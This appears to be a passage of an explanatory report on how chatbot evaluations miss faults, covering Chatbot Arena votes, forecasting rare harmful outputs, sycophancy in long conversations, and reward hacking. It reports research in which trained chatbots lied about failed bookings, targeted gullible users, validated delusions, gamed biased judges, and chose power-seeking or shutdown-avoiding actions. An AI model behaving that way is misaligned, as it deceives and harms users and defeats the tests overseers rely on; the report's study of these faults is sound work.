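Gostev also looked at how often people pressed Chatbot Arena's "both are bad" button in comparisons between the 25 strongest models. Voters rejected both answers about 17 to 20% of the time before reasoning models appeared. The share fell to about 12% after OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and later to about 9%. For software questions that require expertise, it fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026, but it fell less clearly for questions on medicine, finance and law. Gostev warns that people may now ask harder questions than they used to.

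Voters' standards can change too. Chen and colleagues found that people rejected unchanged models more often over time, while the rankings stayed stable. Both returning and new voters contributed to this. Returning voters, whom the researchers could track only by network address, became harsher by 1.9 percentage points a month. People who first voted in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than those who had arrived in 2023. If standards continued to rise after the study ended in August 2024, Gostev's figures understate how much the models have improved.

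Chen and colleagues propose using models that never change to correct for changes in voters. Of the 18 fixed models that voters judged most often, 17 showed a significant rise in rejections. The researchers could therefore estimate the change in voters from some models and subtract it from the results of others, which reduced the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month.

A developer could do the same by keeping two old models in every test. If the rejection rate for the current models rises from 12% to 15%, and the old pair's rate also rises by three points, the voters have probably become stricter. If the old pair's rate stays the same, either the current models have become worse or people have started asking them harder questions. This method can reveal a fault that has spread to all the current models, but only if voters dislike it enough to reject both answers.

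### Forecasting faults too rare to observe

Neither collecting votes nor reading answers can reliably find a fault that occurs once in ten million responses, yet a popular chatbot would produce it hundreds of times a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict such faults from tests in which the faults never occurred.

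Their method relies on the variation in a chatbot's answers to the same message. They define a message's elicitation probability as the chance that an answer to it shows a particular behaviour. A message that gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts will look safe in an ordinary test, but it is closer to failure than one that gets a harmful answer once in a billion.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that taking only one answer to each request can miss a lot of harmful behaviour. They sent 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. The model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they took one answer to each, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when they took 10,000 answers to each.

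Jones and colleagues estimate the elicitation probability *p* of every test message and convert it to a score, ψ. They then look at *S*, the share of messages that score higher than a given ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that among the highest scores the logarithm of this share should follow a nearly straight line:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p) \qquad \ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

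The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate the top score among many more messages. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the most dangerous message in a typical batch of 100 gets a harmful answer once in a million (10⁶) attempts, and the most dangerous in a test of 1,000 gets one once in 10,000 (10⁴). With ten times as many messages, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line stays straight, the exponent shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in messages.

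| Number of messages | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 | Forecast |

The same line can predict what share of messages will exceed a chosen elicitation probability. It can also predict the chance of at least one harmful answer if users send each message once. That chance can be high even when no single message is likely to produce a harmful answer. For example, if a million messages each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

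### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 messages to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time across all settings, and 86% of the time when they used 900 messages to predict the result for 90,000. The average error across all settings was still a factor of about 50, because some forecasts were much further off.

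The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they make a model look safer than it is.

The researchers also had a model write 100,000 sets of standing instructions for ordinary assistants, in fields such as sales and medicine. They predicted how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown under the worst of these sets. Their predictions were off by an average of five percentage points. But the test used multiple-choice questions, and a model may behave differently in open conversation.

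These forecasts all assume that the test messages come from the same mix as those after release. The researchers could also check their forecasts only for sets up to about 1,000 times the size of the test, because generating billions of messages would have cost too much. A developer who tests 1,000 messages and wants a forecast for a billion has to extrapolate about 1,000 times further than the researchers could check.

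An independent test gave worse results. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used real WildChat messages labelled "toxic" and measured the chance that an answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven open models they tried. They explain that the line may not stay straight, and that a test may lack a rare kind of message that later causes the worst failures. If one message in 5,000 comes from a person in a manic episode, a test of 1,000 messages has an 82% chance of containing none, while a million messages after release would contain about 200. Scores on the other messages may be of little use for predicting how the model will respond to those people.

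Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst scores follow the line more closely. In their two main experiments, this training reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60. They tested the method only on fairly small models, and they warn that a model trained on a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

Estimating elicitation probabilities can also take a lot of computation. Jones and colleagues reduced it in most experiments by calculating the probability of one specific harmful sentence, but this misses every other way of giving the same instructions. Angell and colleagues instead collect answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correct for how much more likely that version was to give them. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary repeated sampling, and the method also worked for sycophancy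 and invented facts.

Even with estimates that take less work, a developer has to define a behaviour before forecasting it, but someone who reads 3,000 ordinary answers may notice a fault that nobody had thought to define.

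## Which problems appear only in long conversations and real use?

A careful reader who judges answers one at a time can miss harm that builds up over a series of acceptable-looking answers. Suppose the café owner talks to the same chatbot every evening for three months. It calls her plan promising, helps her choose a location and drafts her letter of resignation. When her brother raises doubts, it agrees with her that he has never supported her. No single reply is outrageous, but by the end she has given up her salary and stopped discussing the plan with anyone else.

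A side-by-side comparison would cover only the first few minutes of a long conversation. Much longer comparisons would be awkward to run. If people send each message to both models, the two conversations could differ so much after a dozen turns that a reply to one model would make no sense in the other conversation. Comparisons also usually start without memory of earlier chats, rarely include people in crisis, and end before anyone has acted on the advice.

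### How validation builds up

Validation can escalate because people treat a chatbot's agreement as evidence. A user mentions an idea, the chatbot agrees, and the user comes back with a stronger version of it. If the user updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, then after *n* agreements:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times r^n$$

Here *r* is how many times more likely the user thinks the chatbot is to agree with a good idea than with a bad one. Suppose the café owner at first gives her plan a 20% chance of being good (odds of 1 to 4) and assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to praise a good plan as a bad one. Three rounds of praise should then raise her estimate to 67%, and six should raise it to 94%. But if the chatbot praises every plan, the true value of *r* is 1, and the praise should not have changed her estimate.

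*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates users who reason perfectly from what they assume about the chatbot. Each user began undecided between two hypotheses and talked to a chatbot for 100 rounds. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations for each rate of sycophancy they tested. The more often the chatbot was sycophantic, the more often users spiralled into a false belief, and sycophancy caused more spiralling than invented facts alone. A simulation can show that careful reasoning doesn't prevent these spirals, but it can't show how often they happen to real people.

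Tests of real chatbots suggest that the danger of validation depends on what the chatbot validates. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compares conversations with delusional users and matched conversations with users who were only distressed. Among the open models' emotionally validating replies, 73–81% were unsafe in the delusional conversations, compared with 28–38% in the others. For the two proprietary models, the figure was below 5% in both kinds of conversation.

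The same experiment measured streaks of replies that accepted the user's premise. After at least four such replies in a row, the average safety score was 0.239 in delusional conversations and 0.603 in distressed ones. This correlation doesn't show that the streaks lowered the scores, since a model that accepts one delusional claim is probably more likely to accept the next anyway. But it fits the idea that accepting a false premise makes it harder to intervene later.

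*AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that long conversations can amplify delusion-related language. When the researchers gave the chatbot a score for such language at each turn, the effect shrank or reversed. A chatbot may therefore be able to stop the amplification if something alerts it to how the conversation is developing.

Few tests of sycophancy run long enough to catch problems that appear only in long conversations. According to *SPINE* (2026), most use single answers or short rebuttals. *SPINE* instead challenges the model for up to 25 turns, basing each challenge on the model's last reply. Even a long sycophancy test can miss other problems. *CoMPASS* (2026) measures whether chatbots encourage emotional attachment, and points out that a chatbot can do so without agreeing with anything false.

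### A study of 1.5 million conversations

The largest study of such problems in real use is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. The researchers took a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from Claude's consumer website between 12 and 19 December 2025 and looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values.

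A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as ordinary programming help, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one from "none" to "severe" on the three kinds of distortion. It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: vulnerability, emotional attachment, dependence on the chatbot, and treating it as an authority. To protect privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of the conversations themselves.

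Anthropic gives these rates for severe cases in its own account of the study:

| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms that a government plot is real | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | A user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | A user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

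At the first rate, 0.076%, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would have about a 47% chance of containing no such case. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily.

Moderate cases are more common, and rates vary widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with about 5% in health and less than 1% in software development. Software accounted for about 40% of all conversations, so an average over all of Claude's use would largely hide the problem.

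Claude most often validated false beliefs that users already held, with words such as "CONFIRMED" or "100% certain", and seldom invented them. In most of the groups of conversations about distorted beliefs, the problem worsened as the conversation went on, and users treated each confirmation as proof. Conversations about value judgements and actions were usually more stable. Users kept asking for another verdict on a partner or another message to send, and Claude kept providing them.

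"Potential" does not mean anyone came to harm. The researchers also found signs that users had adopted a distorted belief (0.048% of conversations) or taken an action they regretted (0.018%). Some users had sent a message Claude wrote to a partner or relative and then told Claude that "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never return to the conversation to mention it.

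The rates also depend on Claude's ratings. On 50 conversations that humans had also labelled, Opus matched the human rating exactly 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. In a separate check, the first filter wrongly removed about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential. The study covers one company's chatbot and treats each conversation separately, so it can't follow somebody like the café owner through three months of chats.

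### Users liked many of these conversations

Sharma and colleagues then applied the same ratings to 563,612 conversations that users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the users' ratings were positive. For all three kinds of distortion, the share was higher in conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential.

The result reversed when users appeared to have acted against their own values or judgement, with those conversations getting substantially fewer thumbs-up than average. The method partly explains this, because the researchers identified many such cases by expressions of regret, and someone who has just written "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to press thumbs-up. The finding on value judgements is especially uncertain because the researchers had found no confirmed examples to check that classifier against.

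More worryingly, users who seemed to have adopted a distorted belief still rated their conversations above average. They had not discovered the mistake, so they had no reason to complain. Waiting until people have acted on advice therefore doesn't guarantee a more accurate rating.

These are ratings of whole conversations by people who chose to give feedback. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply, so the data can't show that they would have picked the harmful answer in a side-by-side comparison. But the overall thumbs-up rate would not have alerted a developer to the problem. From October 2024 to October 2025, the share of thumbs-up rose from 75.7% to 83.7%, while the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential also rose.

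The researchers could not explain the rise in disempowerment potential. It was sharpest around June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but continued gradually for months. More vulnerable people may have started giving feedback, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal matters. Users may also have complained less about simple failures as models improved, which would make the remaining problems a larger share of the feedback.

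### The preference-model experiment

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model would favour disempowering answers. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that ended with an opportunity for such an answer, for example a user asking Claude to make a decision for them. The researchers kept the 360 that most reliably drew disempowering answers from a model instructed to give them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each without that instruction, and a grader marked the disempowering ones.

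The test used best-of-N sampling, in which a preference model scores *N* answers and picks the highest-scoring one. As *N* increased, the share of disempowering answers among the picks would rise if the model scored them higher than other answers, and fall if it scored them lower. The share barely changed with a preference model that Anthropic had trained to give high scores to helpful, honest and harmless answers.

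Overall, this preference model is closer to neutral on disempowering answers, although it "sometimes prefers" them, as the paper's introduction stresses. Using it to choose answers would not make the problem much worse, but it would not remove it either.

Some of the answers that counted as disempowering also look harmless. In one example, an overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten asks Claude to "just decide for me". One answer tells the user to eat, take a short break and then work on a report for 45 minutes. The other gives much the same advice but leaves the decision to the user. The preference model scored the first at 0.838 and the second at −0.139, and many people would agree with it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their grader sometimes rated answers with identical advice differently because one added a phrase like "you know best". The experiment also covered only the last reply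 in each of 360 artificial conversations, so it does not test what happens when the preference model influences a whole conversation.

### Safeguards that weaken in long chats

A chatbot's safety behaviour can also get worse over a long conversation. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules.

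OpenAI published this on the day it was sued over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o's safety almost entirely with single messages. According to the complaint, GPT-4o responded safely to requests for self-harm instructions 100% of the time in a single-prompt test, but only 73.5% of the time in a multi-turn test.

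OpenAI reported those scores in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and explained that it had deliberately made the multi-turn test harder and expected lower scores. The 26.5-point gap therefore combines the effects of longer conversations and harder questions. To separate them, OpenAI would have to ask the same question at the start of a conversation and again after many turns. The comparison still shows that a model with a perfect score on the older test can do much worse in harder, longer conversations.

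OpenAI has since added two tests for these situations, both using difficult conversations, to its pre-release safety review. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 on these tests. The share of acceptable answers rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and from 50.7% to 97.6% on emotional reliance. The August version had been in use for weeks before OpenAI published its low scores, which suggests that the earlier release checks had left out a lot.

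A fixed set of conversations still can't show how a model's early replies affect what the user says later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a newer method, in which another model plays a user in distress and responds to the chatbot's replies. Graders check every reply instead of only the last, and OpenAI reports the share of replies that follow its rules. That share can make long conversations look safer than they are. If 99% of replies were acceptable and failures were independent, a conversation with 100 replies would have a 63% chance of containing at least one failure. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower that chance, so publishing the share of conversations with any failure would also help.

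Warning signs can also be spread over several chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short "safety summaries" that carry these signs from one chat to the next in rare, high-risk cases. In tests on GPT-5.5 Instant that spanned several conversations, safe responses increased by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the rates before and after, so it is unclear how many unsafe responses remain.

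OpenAI also checked whether the summaries made everyday chats worse, and found that users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without them. A preference test on everyday chats would therefore have given OpenAI no reason to add this safeguard.

### Rating an answer after the outcome

One remedy is to ask people for a rating later, when they know how the advice turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, explain why this could help. Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict its consequences, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. In simplified form, the two ratings are:

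$$\text{immediate rating} = \sum_s b(s)\,U(s) \qquad \text{hindsight rating} = \sum_s P(s)\,U(s)$$

Here *s* is a possible outcome, *U* is its value to the user, *b* is the probability the user assigns to it after the conversation, and *P* is its actual probability.

Suppose a successful café is worth 1 to the owner, a failed one −1 and no café 0, and that the real chance of success is 30%. If praise convinces her that the chance is 80%, she opens the café and values the advice at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. In hindsight, the expected value of that advice is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. A warning that persuades her not to open is worth 0 both times, so the praise rates higher than the warning at first but lower, on average, in hindsight.

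Liang and colleagues tested this with a shopping assistant. The customer needed a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot could see which products had it. The researchers trained one version of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after a simulated purchase. A larger language model simulated the customers and generated the training ratings.

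They then had 200 people shop with one of the two versions. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could also return what they had bought. In the table, real benefit is −1 for a purchase without the required feature, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
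|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants rated the chatbots almost the same immediately after the conversation, although one chatbot left people much worse off. Each participant used only one version, so nobody compared them side by side, but the result is clear evidence that a rating at the end of a conversation can miss a serious fault.

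Shopping outcomes are unusually easy to check. The product either had the feature or didn't, and buyers found out within minutes. The café owner may wait a year for her result and still not know how much of it was due to the chatbot. Developers would also have to reach people long after the conversation, and those who reply may differ from those who don't. These difficulties matter most for personal advice, where a relationship may end for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

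Simulating outcomes avoids the wait for real ones. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the chatbot's answer can't influence it. The chatbot then gains nothing by making the user too optimistic. But a simulation that makes cafés look better than they are would still reward bad advice. The researchers acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

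Hindsight also works only if the outcome exposes the mistake. A person who believes their neighbours are spying on them may never see such an outcome, so a developer needs someone other than the user to judge the conversation.

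## What happens when a model is trained on the preferences that later test it?

Developers often use human preferences both to train a chatbot and to test it. If people's choices contain the same error both times, such as favouring undeserved praise, training makes the favoured behaviour more common and the test scores that change as an improvement.

### A shared error in numbers

Suppose the training reward for an answer, *r*, is the sum of its true quality, *q*, and an error, *e*:

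$$r = q + e$$

Suppose also that a chatbot's possible answers to the café owner vary independently in quality and in error, each with a standard deviation of one point. If training makes the chatbot give the sort of answer that would score highest out of 16 attempts, the average reward rises by 2.5 points. Quality and error vary equally, so each accounts for half of the rise. The answers are 1.25 points better, and the other 1.25 points come from things like extra praise, which she enjoys but which doesn't help her plan.

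The result of a later test depends on ρ, the correlation between its errors and those in the reward. If the errors are equally large:

$$\text{rise on the test} = \Delta q + \rho\,\Delta e$$

| Errors in the test | ρ | Rise on the test | True rise in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the reward | 1 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Partly shared | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.25 |
| Independent | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

A test with the same errors as the training preferences would show twice the real improvement. If the error varied twice as much as the quality, the error would account for four-fifths of the measured improvement.

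Quality can also fall while the reward rises. In an early demonstration, described in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), researchers optimised answers for one preference model and checked them with a separate "gold" model that stood in for true quality. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell. A developer who looked only at the first model's scores would have missed the decline.

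### When the argument fails

If a test's errors are independent of the errors in the training reward, the test will, on average, measure only the real improvement. It is hard to build such a test by collecting more votes, because although new raters cancel out the individual quirks of the old ones, they will also enjoy praise if most people do.

Language models that judge answers also share errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites an analysis in which nine leading models from seven families were worth only about two independent votes. According to *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a model trained on a judge's scores picks up the judge's systematic mistakes, and using a panel of judges doesn't remove the mistakes they share.

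*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more direct test. The researchers gave a judge a known bias, for example towards answers that praise themselves, and trained models on its scores. In several runs the biased score kept rising while the score without the bias stalled or fell. These models also did worse on tests in their own subject. Yet for some of them, scores barely dropped on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of Arena prompts for which a language model picks the better answer. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge happened to favour the same tricks.

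The argument also fails if the reward doesn't favour the fault. Anthropic's preference model, for instance, was roughly neutral towards disempowering answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, public preference models scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for about 30 to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring reply from a growing number of attempts increased sycophancy on those questions and decreased it on the others.

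Like John Schulman, the researchers suspect that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own messages, partly because people who hold a misconception reward answers that agree with it.

### Training on users' approval

In April 2025, OpenAI used thumbs feedback both in GPT-4o's training reward and in the A/B test that followed. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already shown in simulation that training on such feedback can go badly wrong (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs feedback from language models playing users.

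| Conversation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user feels tempted by drugs, theft or violence | Encourage the user |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks |
| A user asks a political question | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful replies. The researchers then changed the first scenario so that only a small share of users rewarded them, and described those users in ways that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else normal advice. It still learned to target them when their descriptions did not call them gullible.

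A side-by-side comparison could make this look like a small improvement. If the vulnerable 2% always chose the trained model and everyone else split evenly, it would win 51% of the votes. Paid raters might never mention the details that trigger the harmful replies, in which case the two models would tie.

Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity did little better. They often showed no change after the training, and none at all when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. With this filtering, the chatbot in the booking scenario stopped lying about bookings but began steering users away from making them.

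Language models played all the users, and some scenarios were unrealistic. For example, simulated users who took the chatbot's harmful advice had a good experience and rated later replies more highly. The study therefore shows that a chatbot can learn through training to find and target vulnerable users if they reward harmful answers, but not how many real users would reward such answers.

A later Meta study, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), found milder problems using the heart, or "Love", reactions that users can add to the Meta AI chatbot's answers. Only about one answer in 1,000 gets one. The researchers trained a model to predict these reactions and used it both to evaluate new versions of the chatbot and as a training reward. Its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual changes in hearts across ten earlier versions, but Meta had not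 trained any of those versions to earn hearts.

The researchers then trained three versions of a larger Llama 3 model, varying only how much weight they gave to predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million messages in an A/B test.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 9.7% more | 4% lower | 2.0% |
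| 0.3 | 28% more | 16% lower | 2.8% |

People often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so training on hearts taught the chatbot to say goodbye. The version that weighted hearts most heavily sometimes did so in reply after reply, for no reason. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The number of hearts grew most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

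If Meta had judged the A/B test by hearts alone, it would have favoured the version with the lowest helpfulness score. Meta could detect the loss of helpfulness because it also scored the answers with a preference model based on expert raters' choices. Han and colleagues recommend using predicted hearts only alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. They did not report whether vulnerable users got worse answers than others, so their study neither confirms nor contradicts the targeting that Williams and colleagues found.

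### The best of 27 variants

A developer can also fit a model to a test without further training, by testing many variants and releasing the one that scores highest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on the site's ranking for models that read images. Google had tested ten. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with both companies.

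Suppose all 27 variants are equally good, with a true rating of *R*. Each measured rating differs from *R* by chance, with a standard error of *s*. The highest of 27 such measurements is on average about two standard errors too high:

$$E[\text{highest of 27 ratings}] \approx R + 2.0\,s$$

After 1,000 decisive votes against equally strong opponents, the standard error of a model's win rate is about 1.6 percentage points. Near a 50% win rate, each percentage point corresponds to about seven rating points, so *s* is about 11 rating points.

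| Equally good variants | Standard errors too high | Rating points too high after 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

An extra 22 points matters because only 26 points separated the first and tenth models in Arena's text ranking of November 2026.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, a reply from the team behind Chatbot Arena, puts the advantage at about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. Singh and colleagues found a much larger advantage in their simulations, although they gave it as about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 for twenty in another. Their simulated variants differed in strength, and LMArena objected that they had chosen the size of those differences arbitrarily.

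Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to the site. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer who can choose to publish only the higher score still benefits from the noise.

LMArena also pointed out that new votes remove this advantage. If the best variant's first 1,000 votes overstate its score by 22 points, 1,000 new votes will reduce the excess to about 11 points, and 9,000 new votes will reduce it to about two. But new votes correct only for luck. If one of the 27 variants wins because it flatters people more, new voters will probably like the flattery too. LMArena wrote that any sizeable gain must come from "substantial model improvements", which is true only if what voters like is an improvement.

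### Training on Arena's data

Private tests also give developers examples of what Arena's visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. LMArena put the share of open models at 40.9% and accused the researchers of leaving out models such as Llama. Much of this dispute was about definitions, because the researchers had counted fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%, and the two groups together come to 38.6%.

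Access to the data helps partly because some messages from visitors recur. In a sample of messages sent to Cohere's models, 7.3% of those from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January 2025.

To measure how much a developer could gain, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, using GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested each copy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

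| Arena's share of the training data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The researchers concluded that the gains were specific to Arena and might reflect overfitting, in which a model adapts to the test without improving in general. LMArena objected that Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts and no human votes, so the experiment can't show how much a model would gain on Arena itself.

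The MMLU scores are also weak evidence of overfitting, because a chatbot can become much better at conversation without learning more academic facts. To find out whether the higher win rate came from better answers, the researchers would have needed to check their accuracy and usefulness separately.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. The launch announcement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, mentioned "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that this score put that version second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. People who tried the public version soon noticed that it didn't give the expressive, emoji-filled answers that voters had seen.

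LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a "customized model to optimize for human preference". The public version came 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

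Meta said it routinely experimented with different versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the company had labelled the model experimental and that the site did not specifically forbid customised versions. But it adds that Meta had not pointed out that the result didn't apply to the downloadable version. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the company had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

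Voters genuinely preferred the experimental version's answers. The gap between second and 32nd place suggests how far a developer can raise a model's ranking by tuning it for preference, but the rankings don't show how much of the gap came from better answers and how much from style. Style probably contributed, because the experimental version ranked lower when Arena corrected for emotional tone.

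### What Arena changed

LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine for Cohere in early 2025. It nevertheless changed several rules over the next year and a half:

- In July 2025, the site tightened its filter for heavily repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of votes. It also adopted an improved method of giving less weight to comparisons that appear often.
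- Since September 2025, it has labelled the score of any model that it tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until the model has enough new votes. Arena doesn't say how many are enough.
- By April 2026, a developer that wanted a ranking at launch for a model available only on Arena had to confirm in writing that it would release the same model. Arena removes the model if the public version differs or doesn't appear within two weeks.

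The written confirmation addresses the Maverick problem, and the new votes reduce the advantage of a variant that scored well by luck. But Singh and colleagues had also asked the site to publish the results of every private test and to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in October 2026, requires neither. Arena also gives developers conversation data from their private tests to help them improve their models, and its voters may then judge those models.

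## What can tests aimed at a named behaviour find?

A developer that knows which fault to look for can test for it directly, whether or not users like it. If two models praise a budget that leaves out rent, they may tie in a side-by-side comparison, but both fail a test that checks whether they point out the omission.

### From a definition to a rate

Suppose a developer wants to know how often its chatbot praises business plans that can't work. It first defines the behaviour, for example as calling a plan sound without mentioning a flaw that would make it fail. It then writes 300 requests for an opinion on a plan, each with one such flaw in the budget. A grader, usually another language model with written instructions, marks whether each of the chatbot's answers mentions the flaw.

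If the chatbot misses the flaw in 10% of its test answers, its true miss rate on similar requests is probably between about 7% and 14%. A side-by-side comparison with a model that never missed the flaw would need about 1,050 votes to detect the difference, even if voters spotted every omission.

The developer chose requests that invite the fault, so the 10% doesn't measure how often it occurs in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report of test results published with that model, gives the same warning. OpenAI built several of its safety tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates are much better for comparing models than for estimating how often users encounter a fault.

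### Comparing chatbots with people

Most requests for advice have no planted flaw and no agreed correct answer. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, therefore compared chatbots' answers with people's. They borrowed the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the image of ourselves that we want others to accept, and defined social sycophancy as protecting the user's face too much. Their test covers four forms of it:

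- validation: telling users that their feelings or views are understandable
- indirectness: offering vague suggestions instead of clear advice
- framing: accepting the assumptions in a question without challenging them
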